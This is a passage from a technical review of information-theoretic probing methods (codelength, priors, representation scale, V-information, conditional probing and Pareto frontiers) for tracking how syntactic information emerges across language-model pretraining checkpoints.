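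The method also shows when there is too little data to judge. With 461 examples and a tolerance of 0.1, Whitney and colleagues could report only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers. With the larger dataset, layer 1 reached the tolerance after about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed the full 475,000, and layer 0 never reached it.

Studies normally use the same dataset for every checkpoint, which makes the comparison between checkpoints fair, but the point in pretraining at which codelength levels off may depend on the dataset's size. Codelength mostly reflects how fast a probe learns when the dataset is small, but approaches n times the final loss when it is very large, and should then level off at about the same time as cross-entropy. Two studies of the same model could therefore place the plateau at different checkpoints only because one had more labels. Repeating the measurement on a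 tenth of the data would show whether dataset size has this effect. Using SDL also helps, although early checkpoints may never reach a tolerance strict enough to distinguish the late ones, in which case the measurement gives only a lower bound on their SDL.

### The choice of prior

The variational codelength grows with the distance between the trained probe and a prior, so the prior determines which probes take few bits to encode. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) calls this a fundamental problem, because a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour particular probes.

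The weight that took about 1.2 bits to encode in the earlier example would take none under a prior identical to its trained distribution. Centring the prior on the probe from one checkpoint would reduce the bits needed to encode that probe almost to zero, and could increase the bits needed for probes from other checkpoints. A less obvious choice of prior could have a milder version of the same effect.

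Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, respond by choosing the best prior for each representation, so that none is penalized for a badly chosen one. They score a probe and its prior by the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability the probe assigns to all the labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is the codelength that the exact posterior would achieve. For each representation, they try linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, tune the strength of the penalty on large weights, and keep the combination with the highest evidence.

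Over 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pretrained ones, but this is an easy test because Immer and colleagues drew a fresh random vector for every token, so the vectors contained no information. An untrained network would be a harder baseline because it at least preserves word identity. Strictly, the codelength should also include the bits needed to specify the chosen prior. Specifying one of a thousand penalty strengths takes only 10 bits, but specifying a separate strength for every weight, as Immer and colleagues did in one experiment, could take thousands.

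The online code needs no prior, but it only partly avoids the problem, because the starting weights, the optimiser and the learning rate make some probes quicker to reach than others. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also depend on the probing algorithm. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes, and some of their complexity measures don't involve a prior.

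The practical answer for a series of checkpoints is to choose one prior in advance and use it for all of them, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did. This prevents researchers from adjusting the prior to get a result, but the chosen prior could still happen to favour late checkpoints.

### The scale of the representations

If every hidden state doubles in size between two checkpoints and nothing else changes, a linear probe can make exactly the same predictions by halving its weights. The data codelength then stays the same, but the model codelength changes if the prior is a normal distribution with a fixed width. The derivation below is based on the formula for the variational code and is not a published finding.

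Let a weight's trained distribution have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation s. The cost of the weight in bits is

log₂(s/σ) + (μ² + σ²)/(2s² ln 2) − 1/(2 ln 2).

The first term is the price of precision and the second is the price of size. When the hidden states double, μ and σ both halve. The first term rises by exactly 1 bit, because the weight now needs twice the precision. The second falls to a quarter of its value. The total change is

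1 − 3(μ² + σ²)/(8s² ln 2) ≈ 1 − 0.54(μ² + σ²)/s².

Halving a weight's mean μ and standard deviation σ therefore shortens its code if √(μ² + σ²) is above about 1.36s, where s is the prior's standard deviation. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the code for a weight with mean 3 falls from 9.1 bits to 5.2, while the code for a weight with mean 1 rises from 3.3 bits to 3.8. Retraining the probe might find a shorter code than halving does, so an increase could be smaller than this, and a decrease will be at least this large if training finds the best solution.

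Doubling the hidden states has the same effect as doubling the width of the prior. If the prior starts out too narrow for the weights the probe needs, the codelength falls as the hidden states grow and the prior fits better, then rises again once the prior becomes too wide. A linear probe that reads vectors of 1,024 numbers and chooses among 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, so half a bit per weight is about 23 kbits, more than a quarter of the 85-kbit codelength of the real tags on ELMo's layer 1.

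With this error, accuracy and data cost stay flat while model cost falls, which would otherwise suggest that syntax had become easier to read.

Hidden states change in size during training. Many recent models, including Pythia, normalise the input to each block of layers. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the next block's computation then depends much more on a hidden state's direction than on its size, so the size can drift with little effect on the model. They measured activations at the token that receives most of the spare attention, usually the first in the text. In training runs continued from near the peak, the median activation at that token kept rising without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and fell by 11% to 18% with it. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of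 attention and MLP layers grew late in training, and attributes this to the same freedom to drift. BERT instead normalises each block's output, which should limit the drift but doesn't prevent it entirely, since the model learns how much to rescale the result.

The prior from Louizos and colleagues removes most of the problem, at least in one of its two versions. The weights attached to each input coordinate share one width, z, and the prior on z is proportional to 1/|z|, which makes it uniform over orders of magnitude. The codelength for z depends only on the ratio of its uncertainty to its mean, and the codelength for the remaining weights depends on their values after division by z. Halving the mean and the uncertainty of z therefore halves all the attached weights without changing the codelength. Each coordinate has its own z, so the weights can adjust in this way even if some coordinates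 grow and others shrink.

Three difficulties remain:

- In the other version, the horseshoe prior, the researcher sets an overall scale. Its long tails make large weights cheap, so it should be less sensitive than a normal prior, but it isn't scale-free.
- The 1/|z| prior doesn't add up to 1, so it can't define a complete code. The usual formula fixes the missing constant by giving a fully pruned group a cost of zero. Differences between checkpoints are unaffected, but a codelength ratio would change if one added the same constant to both codelengths.
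- The formula doesn't change with scale, but training might. A probe that starts from the same small weights at every checkpoint has further to go when the hidden states are small, and a limit on epochs may stop it before it arrives.

The unequal training distance also affects the online code. Dividing the hidden states at each checkpoint by their typical size before training the probe helps with this and with the horseshoe prior's sensitivity to scale. The calculation of typical size should exclude the first token of each text, where a few coordinates can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. Rescaling can't supply the constant missing from the 1/|z| prior, so with that prior, differences in bits are safer to compare than ratios.

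Mixing layers creates a related problem. Fayyaz and colleagues found that in XLNet, a relative of BERT, the embedding layer has far smaller vectors than the other layers. A probe that learns a weight for each layer can weight a layer heavily merely to compensate for its small vectors. The probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues learn such weights, so a shift in the weights over pretraining could reflect a change in vector size. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalising each layer before mixing.

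### Repeated words in the test data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the test data caused much of the trouble that codelength was meant to solve. A probe could label a test item from memory if the same words appear in the training data with only one label. By their count, this is true of 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and 38% of the dependency items in the English Web Treebank.

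They then removed these items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy, using ordinary MLP probes. Plain accuracy separated the two models easily. On the remaining items, part-of-speech accuracy was 83.0% for BERT and 28.0% for the random copy, and dependency-label accuracy was 80.6% for BERT and 42.4% for the copy.

But accuracy had also separated BERT from its random copy before the filtering. The percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply that part-of-speech accuracy on the full test set was about 97% for BERT and 80% for the random copy. Voita and Titov's random ELMo, which kept the trained embeddings, was only about two points behind the trained model. The choice of baseline may therefore explain as much of the disagreement as the repeated words do.

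Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether codelength is needed with large datasets. For a simple probe with p weights and n labels, a standard approximation says that encoding the model takes about (p/2) log n bits. Two representations of the same size would then have the same model codelength, so measuring it would add nothing. But the approximation doesn't suit these probes. For the linear probe with 46,000 weights and the Penn Treebank's 950,000 labels, it gives about 458 kbits, more than five times the total codelength that Voita and Titov measured on ELMo's layer 1 with a larger probe. With a prior that favours small probes, most of the weights take almost no bits to encode, and how many do depends on the representation. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

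Their finding about repetition still applies to codelength. In the online code, later blocks repeat words from earlier ones, so a representation that merely makes words easy to identify will shorten the code. Immer and colleagues avoided this in their part-of-speech tests by splitting the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test data. Someone tracking syntax over checkpoints could do the same, or compute a separate codelength for words with more than one possible tag.

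### What to hold fixed between checkpoints

Codelengths at two checkpoints are comparable only if the representations are the only thing that differs. In practice, a researcher should keep the following the same:

- **Data.** The same labelled sentences, in the same order and number, with the same blocks if the code is online. Results on a smaller subset show whether the timing depends on n.
- **Code.** Either variational or online throughout. The ELMo results show that the two can give very different ratios.
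- **Probe and training.** The same architecture, prior, starting weights, optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule. The stopping rule should leave enough time for the slowest checkpoint, which is probably an early one.
- **Layer.** One fixed layer, or the same rule for choosing or mixing layers. Taking the best layer at each checkpoint is also legitimate, but it answers a different question, because the information may move between layers while the best score stays the same.
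- **Scale.** Hidden states divided by their typical size at each checkpoint, separately for each layer if the probe mixes layers.

Training probes with several seeds at each checkpoint would show how far codelength must fall for the drop to exceed noise. Publishing the data and model codelengths in bits beside any ratio to step 0 would also help. If only the model codelength is falling, the first thing to check is whether the scale of the hidden states has changed.

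## V-information: what a limited observer can use

Codelength includes the bits needed to describe a probe, which cause most of its difficulties. V-information, also called usable information, leaves those bits out. The researcher fixes a family of probes in advance, such as all linear ones, and measures how many bits of uncertainty about a label the best probe in the family removes. V-information is also useful for following a model through training, unlike mutual information, which may seem the more obvious measure of the syntax in a representation.

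### Why mutual information cannot show learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that BERT's representation R of a sentence S holds exactly as much information as S itself about T, a syntactic label for one of the words in S. The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that applying a function to a variable can't increase its mutual information with any other variable.

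1. BERT computes R from S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
2. If no two sentences have the same representation, there is a function that maps each R back to its S, however hard it may be to compute.
3. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal.

The argument assumes that every token in every sentence gets a vector that no other token shares. This assumption is weak because there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is continuous. Even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would never coincide if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

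Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely have different final-token vectors in GPT-type models. The proof covers models at random initialisation and after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small. A token's vector in these models depends only on the text up to that token, so it holds the information in that text, not in the whole sentence.

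Neither paper discusses curves over checkpoints, but if the vectors are unique at every checkpoint, their mutual information with the label stays constant throughout pretraining, including at step 0.

Probe-based estimates of mutual information do rise during pretraining. The reason is that

label entropy − probe's cross-entropy = I(T;R) − average KL divergence,

where the divergence is between the true label probabilities given R and the probe's predictions. The label entropy and I(T;R) are both constant, so any rise in the estimate means that the probe's predictions have come closer to the true probabilities. For someone who wants to know the mutual information, that is only a shrinking estimation error. For someone studying how a model learns, it is the whole result.

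*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows how large this error can be. It compares multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and uses the best of 50 MLP probes for each estimate. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, it left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, and BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because a BERT vector that identifies the sentence also identifies the word. The probes had too little data to learn the mapping from BERT's vectors to the tags.

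The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available, since it gives the tightest estimate, and looking for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the argument but conclude that mutual information was never the goal of probing. They note that a table assigning each sentence an arbitrary whole number has as much mutual information with any label as BERT does. This seems the better conclusion for work on checkpoints, where a measure is no help if it gives a trained model and its random initialization the same score.

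### Predictive families and V-entropy

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating example is an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but is useless to anyone who can't do the computation. So they define information relative to an observer who can make only certain kinds of prediction.

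The observer has a set of functions, V, called a predictive family. Each function f takes either an input x or no input, written ∅, and outputs a probability for every possible label. V must satisfy what Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a function in V can make, V also contains a function that makes that prediction whatever the input. Linear probes meet this condition because a probe with all its weights at zero predicts from its constant terms alone.

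The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the input, and V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information is never negative, because the observer can always ignore the input. It is zero if X and Y are independent. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. The arrow shows direction because V-information from X to Y can differ from V-information from Y to X, unlike mutual information. For example, a limited observer may be able to encrypt a message easily but be unable to decrypt it.

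For ordinary probes with free constant terms, H_V(Y|∅) is the label entropy. A researcher therefore estimates V-information by subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on held-out text from the label entropy. The result equals the lower bound on mutual information. It is a reasonable estimate of what a linear probe can extract, though it may be a very poor estimate of mutual information.

The label entropy is the same at every checkpoint, so a curve of V-information over pretraining is the cross-entropy curve upside down. It can show changes that don't appear in accuracy, but no changes beyond those visible in cross-entropy.

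### How training creates usable information

Decrypting a message can increase its V-information about the plans from almost nothing to a great deal, even though it can't increase their mutual information. The data-processing inequality fails for V-information because the observer can use only a limited family of predictors. A function applied to the input can do computation that the observer couldn't, which lets the observer make better predictions. Each layer of a language model is such a function, and pretraining changes what the layers compute.

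The smallest example uses two independent random bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the representation at an early checkpoint has two coordinates, A and B. Together they determine Y, so the mutual information between the representation and Y is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score w₁A + w₂B + c and converts it into a probability that the label is 1. The inputs with label 1 are (0,1) and (1,0), and their scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1), which have label 0, add up to the same amount, so the probe can't give one label a higher average score than the other. Because the loss is convex, varying the scores around that shared average only increases the loss, which is lowest when every score is zero. The probe then gives both labels a probability of one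 half for every input, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the V-information is 0.

Suppose that further training adds a third coordinate that holds A XOR B. A linear probe can now read the label from that coordinate alone. If it gives examples with label 1 a score of 5 and examples with label 0 a score of −5, it always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.993, and the V-information is 0.99 bits. The V-information approaches 1 bit as the probe's weights grow.

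| Coordinates | Mutual information | V-information, linear probes | V-information, MLP probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A, B, A XOR B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An MLP with two hidden units can compute XOR without the new coordinate, so the coordinate adds nothing to its V-information. A researcher using MLP probes would conclude that the model already had the label at the early checkpoint, while one using linear probes would conclude that the model learned it later, and each would be right for the probe family they used. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) similarly argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that whether any two representations count as alike depends on the observer's capacity.

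Something similar could happen with part-of-speech tags. An untrained network's vector for "live" already contains information about the word and a little about its neighbours, but the tag depends on how they combine. A linear probe on this vector can add up evidence from each, but it can't work out a combination that the model hasn't computed.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, one that must be justified from outside the theory. The choice can affect how much information is recovered even among probes designed for the same task. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) reports that a probe modelled on an attention head recovered 28 bits about the syntax tree of an English sentence, while the best structural probe, a simpler design, recovered 23.

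### Equal accuracy, different V-information

Accuracy would have caught the change in the XOR example, since the linear probe goes from guessing to perfect. V-information is more useful when accuracy is the same. Take a binary label with both values equally common, so that its entropy is 1 bit, and two checkpoints at which a probe is 97% accurate. When the probe is right, it gives the true label a probability of 0.80 at the early checkpoint and 0.98 at the late one. When it is wrong, it gives the true label 0.20 at both. The early cross-entropy is

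0.97 × log₂(1/0.80) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.20) ≈ 0.38 bits,

and the same calculation with 0.98 gives 0.10 bits at the late checkpoint.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.38 bits | 0.10 bits |
| V-information | 0.62 bits | 0.90 bits |
| V-information if the probe can rescale its scores | 0.81 bits | 0.91 bits |

The last row is needed because the first three obscure a problem with the early probe, which is badly underconfident. It always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.80, although it is right 97% of the time. Multiplying its weights by about 2.5 would raise that probability to 0.97 and cut the cross-entropy to 0.19 bits. V-information depends on the best probe in the family, and the family of all linear probes includes this rescaled one. The figures of 0.62 and 0.90 are therefore correct only if the family limits the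 size of the weights. Without a limit, the gap between them shrinks from 0.28 bits to 0.10.

Most probing studies do limit the weights, either with an explicit penalty or by stopping training early. A probe with limited weights can make more confident predictions when hidden states are larger, even if the syntax is no easier to separate. This is the same problem of scale that affects codelength. Unrestricted linear probes avoid it because they can undo any invertible linear transformation of the representation. A simple safeguard is to rescale each probe's scores by a single constant, chosen on separate data, before computing the cross-entropy. If the early and late checkpoints still differ after rescaling, overall confidence doesn't explain the difference.

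### Estimating V-information from a sample

Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is notoriously hard to estimate. One popular estimator can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of another grows exponentially with the quantity it estimates. V-information is easier because the family is limited, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose that the log-probabilities from every function in V lie between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true V-information by at most

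4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs attached to N examples. A flexible family can match these signs closely, so it has a high R_N and needs more data. For typical families, both terms shrink as 1/√N.

The guarantee is valid but too loose to confirm a difference of a few hundredths of a bit between late checkpoints, even with a large treebank. Suppose no probe gives a label a probability below 0.001, so B is about 10 bits, and the researcher wants 95% confidence. With 950,000 labels, as in the Penn Treebank training data, the second term alone is about 0.06 bits. With 1,600 labels it is about 1.35 bits, more than the maximum entropy of a binary label. Repeating the measurement with different seeds and test sentences is a more practical check, especially because checkpoints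 tested on the same sentences probably share much of their error.

The theorem also applies to an estimate made by fitting and scoring the probe on the same examples. Probing studies normally score the probe on new text, where a probe trained on limited data usually does worse than the best member of its family would. These studies therefore tend to underestimate V-information. The underestimate is probably largest where the labels are hardest to learn, which may well be at early checkpoints.

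### The cost of finding the probe

V-information depends on the best probe in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. Hewitt and colleagues say that it doesn't measure sample efficiency, and they regard it as a complement to codelength for that reason. The two checkpoints in the online-code example have codelengths of 800 and 560 bits, but V-information is 1.8 bits at both if the four classes are equally common and the shared final loss of 0.2 bits per label is the best the family allows.

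A codelength is roughly n times the conditional V-entropy plus the bits needed to find the probe. V-information can therefore level off while codelength keeps falling, but if V-information is still rising, codelength should normally be falling too. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the information in a whole dataset into what a computationally limited observer can learn and what looks random to it. Their quick estimate of the learnable part is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and the online code calculates the bits needed for its model in the same way.

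Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure that fits between V-information and codelength. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent that starts with a prior and has seen a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R, d_N).

Both terms are cross-entropies on new examples. The agent predicts from label frequencies alone in the first, and also has the representation in the second. With a suitable prior, the measure starts at zero and approaches the V-information of the agent's family as N grows. It can be negative in between if the agent has seen so few examples that using the representation makes its predictions worse.

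Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the measure for 50 dataset sizes, from a single label to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They approximated the agent by training ordinary linear and MLP probes with a penalty on large weights, so the results are in effect learning curves in bits. Three of them matter here:

- For English part-of-speech tags, random word vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it. Both identify the word, so a good enough probe with enough data should do equally well with either.
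- With very few examples of dependency labels, BERT and its relatives gave negative information, because the probes overfitted their large vectors. FastText did not have this problem.
- The part-of-speech curves had almost levelled off by the end of the treebank in every language except Marathi, but the dependency curves were still rising. For dependency labels, even a full treebank may be too small to give a good estimate of V-information.

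The definitions also imply that, if the online code retrains after every label, the sum of the Bayesian mutual information at each dataset size equals the number of bits the representations save compared with encoding the labels from their frequencies. If Bayesian mutual information is plotted against dataset size N, V-information is the height at which the curve levels off, and the saving in codelength is the area under it. Two checkpoints with the same V-information can still differ in Bayesian mutual information at N = 100 or N = 1,000.

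Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to codelength and surplus description length because both grow without limit as the dataset grows. Surplus description length does so only if the tolerance is no higher than the lowest possible loss. Their objection to codelength is sound, but it matters less for checkpoints, where the dataset size is normally fixed.

### Separating context from word identity

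A part-of-speech probe gets most of its information from the word itself. During pretraining, a word's representation might gain information about the word's role in the sentence and lose information about which word it is. The gain and the loss could cancel out, leaving V-information flat while the model was still learning syntax.

The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline, such as a context-free word embedding. Hewitt and colleagues show why this can fail. A representation might encode a word's part of speech only where the word alone leaves it ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score below the baseline and the difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the contextual information of interest.

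Conditional probing gives the baseline to the probe instead. With B now standing for the baseline vector, one probe receives B and the representation R joined together, and another receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in cross-entropy estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R),

which is what the representation adds for someone who already has the baseline. In terms of mutual information, subtraction and conditioning give the same answer, because the representation determines the word. They differ for a linear probe, which may be unable to recover the word from the representation.

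Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes. The figures are bits of V-information beyond the context-free layer.

| Label | Subtraction: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditioning: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |

With subtraction, layer 2 seems to have lost a fifth of the contextual part-of-speech information. Conditioning halves this apparent loss, so part of it was a loss of word identity. The result was clearer for RoBERTa, where subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but conditioning showed that the contextual part persists much deeper into the network.

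These comparisons are between layers, but the method works equally well between checkpoints. It also avoids a weakness of selectivity, which can rise merely because word identity has become harder to decode. The baseline should be the same at every checkpoint, for example a vector that encodes only the word's identity. A model's own embedding layer changes during pretraining, so using it as the baseline would also change H_V(Y|B), and the researcher couldn't tell which of the two terms had caused a change.

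### Usable information during training

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) tracked a measure of this kind while training image classifiers. They define usable information as the label entropy minus the test cross-entropy of a small neural network that predicts the label from the representation. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, to predict only whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about this label rose towards its maximum of 1 bit. Information about the ten individual classes also rose, although the task did not require it, then fell from around epoch 100 until only the odd–even distinction remained.

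The fall appeared with batches of 128 images or fewer and with high learning rates, but not with larger batches or a low learning rate. A network trained on CIFAR-100, with 20 groups of classes as its labels, showed no visible rise and fall. The fall shows that usable information can decrease during successful training, so usable information about a syntactic label may not rise steadily to a plateau. It is weak evidence that information about syntax would fall, because predicting words depends on syntax, while the individual classes were irrelevant to the network's task. A fall seems more likely for fine distinctions in an annotation scheme that make little difference to which word comes next.

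No published study appears to measure V-information for syntactic labels across a language model's checkpoints. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks V-information across layers, not over training. *Representations as Language* (2024) tracks information-theoretic measures tied to part of speech over training steps, but its models learn to turn sentences into semantic representations, and the measures describe how regular the models' representations are. The closest comparison with step 0 is in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, where the attention-like probe could extract about 85% of the syntactic information in a sentence from trained models, but not from an untrained BERT.

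Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, come closest in their choice of models and labels. They trained linear probes for part of speech and three dependency tasks at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. But they scored these probes by selectivity, a measure based on accuracy, and accuracies can't be converted into bits, as the two checkpoints with 97% accuracy show. They also measured how strongly the gradients of the model's loss are concentrated in the directions that a probe reads, compared with a control probe. This concentration first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply in eleven of their twelve tasks, which included word frequencies and word meanings, for Pythia-410M and in nine for Pythia-1B.

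The missing curve would take little extra work to produce. Researchers who have trained probes at a series of checkpoints and kept the held-out cross-entropies can subtract each one from the label entropy. A codelength study could do the same after scoring its trained probes on new sentences. Conditioning on word identity requires one new probe per checkpoint and a single baseline probe for the whole series. The curve would still depend on the chosen family of probes, and it would show what those probes can use, which may differ from what the model itself uses.

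## Probe complexity against accuracy: Pareto frontiers

To measure V-information, researchers must choose one family of probes, and the result can depend on which family they choose. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this choice in *Pareto Probing* by training many probes on the same representation, from very simple to fairly complex, and plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity. If syntax becomes easier to read from the representation during pretraining, a simpler probe should be enough to reach a given accuracy, even if the highest accuracy stays the same.

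They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only criterion for choosing a probe. Always choosing the most accurate probe amounts to building a good tagger. A consistent preference for the simplest probe favours representations that only identify the word, because word identity is the best single clue to part of speech and a very simple probe can't use much else.

### Frontiers, dominance and hypervolume

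A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. If one probe has an accuracy of 0.70 at complexity 0.2 and another has 0.65 at complexity 0.4, the second is not Pareto optimal. The Pareto optimal probes make up the Pareto frontier, where higher accuracy requires a more complex probe.

Pimentel and colleagues compare representations by checking which ones have probes on the joint frontier of all the probes. A representation with no probe there is Pareto dominated. Two representations can together dominate a third that neither dominates alone, for example if one has the best simple probes and the other has the best complex ones.

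The Pareto hypervolume is the area under one representation's frontier. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) defines it more generally as the size of the region where every point is worse than some solution but better than a fixed reference point. For probes, a natural reference point is zero accuracy at the maximum complexity. If the complexity measure is unbounded, the researcher has to set that maximum, because the area would otherwise be infinite. Dividing the area by the maximum gives a number from 0 to 1, which is the best accuracy achievable under a complexity limit, averaged over all limits up to the maximum. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting this number without the frontier itself.

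### Rank, nuclear norm and memorisation

A linear probe multiplies the representation by a matrix W. The singular values of W measure how strongly it responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions in the representation. Two of the complexity measures use them:

- **Rank** is the number of singular values above zero, and so the number of independent directions that the probe reads. A researcher can limit it to r by building W as the product of two matrices that meet in a layer of r numbers. This limits the probe's capacity, since a probe of rank 2 can't compute anything that needs three directions.
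- **The nuclear norm** is the sum of the singular values. The researcher adds λ times this sum to the training loss, and a larger λ produces a smaller matrix. No matrix is impossible, but training favours small ones, so this is a bias and not a limit on capacity.

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 has rank 3 and a nuclear norm of 4.1. Each direction adds 1 to the rank, but the weak third direction adds only 0.1 to the nuclear norm.

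A penalty on the weights also acts as a prior, so the nuclear norm, like codelength, depends on the choice of prior. Pimentel and colleagues equate a penalty on the squared nuclear norm with a normal prior, but the two are equivalent only for matrices of rank 1. A normal prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which is 10.01 in this example, whereas the squared nuclear norm is 16.81.

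The third measure works for any kind of probe. Pimentel and colleagues shuffle the labels among all the words in the training data, train a probe of the same architecture on the shuffled data, and use its training accuracy as the measure of complexity. The shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so high accuracy means the probe can memorise a lot. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, different occurrences of a word can have different labels. A variant also shuffles the words, so the language model processes scrambled sentences and the probe can't use the regularities of real sentences to help it memorise. On English dependency parsing, probes memorised much less when the words were shuffled too.

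This measure has the same weakness as selectivity, because how much a probe can memorise depends on the representation. A context-free vector is the same at every occurrence of "live", so even a huge probe can't assign different labels to two occurrences and will appear simpler than it is. The same probe architecture could also count as more complex at a late checkpoint only because the vectors there are easier to tell apart. That would lower the hypervolume even if syntax were no harder to read.

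### Part-of-speech labels in five languages

Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For every combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a nuclear norm penalty and half with a rank limit. They also trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers, and measured the MLPs' complexity by memorisation.

"Pareto Probing" compared BERT with three kinds of context-free vectors. FastText vectors are learned from text. The "random" vectors give each word a fixed random vector, which identifies the word but contains no other information. The "one-hot" vectors also start out random, but they are adjusted as the probe trains. None of these is a baseline for BERT at step 0 of pretraining, because even an untrained BERT mixes some information about neighbouring words into each word's vector.

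At every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm, a probe on fastText or one-hot vectors predicted part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish more accurately than any probe on BERT. In English, the most accurate simple probes used one-hot vectors, and the most accurate complex ones used ALBERT.

This result depends partly on the complexity measure, as the part-of-speech hypervolumes show:

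| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT / fastText / one-hot | Rank: BERT / fastText / one-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.73 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.70 |

When complexity is measured by rank, BERT is ahead of fastText in two of the three languages and ahead of one-hot vectors in all three. The nuclear norm may understate the complexity of probes on one-hot vectors, because it covers only the matrix W. A probe that can also lengthen the vectors can make the same predictions with a smaller norm for W. This can't explain fastText's results, because its vectors stay fixed. Immer and colleagues, using their Bayesian measure, also found that fastText suits some tasks better than BERT, so fastText's lead under the nuclear norm isn't only an artefact of that measure.

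Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the task and don't conclude that BERT lacks syntactic information. A simple baseline supports their explanation. It gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. Its accuracy was 86% in English, between 83% and 87% in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, and 72% in Marathi. In English, a model can therefore gain only 14 points by using context, and some of the baseline's errors are on unknown words, where spelling or word meaning may be enough to predict the tag.

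The MLP frontiers for these labels were also nearly flat, since small probes did about as well as large ones. A flat frontier gives almost no information beyond the accuracy of a single probe.

### Full parsing as a harder task

A second task, labelling dependency relations (arc labelling), is somewhat harder, and lookup reaches 68% in English. Pimentel and colleagues also tested full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on.

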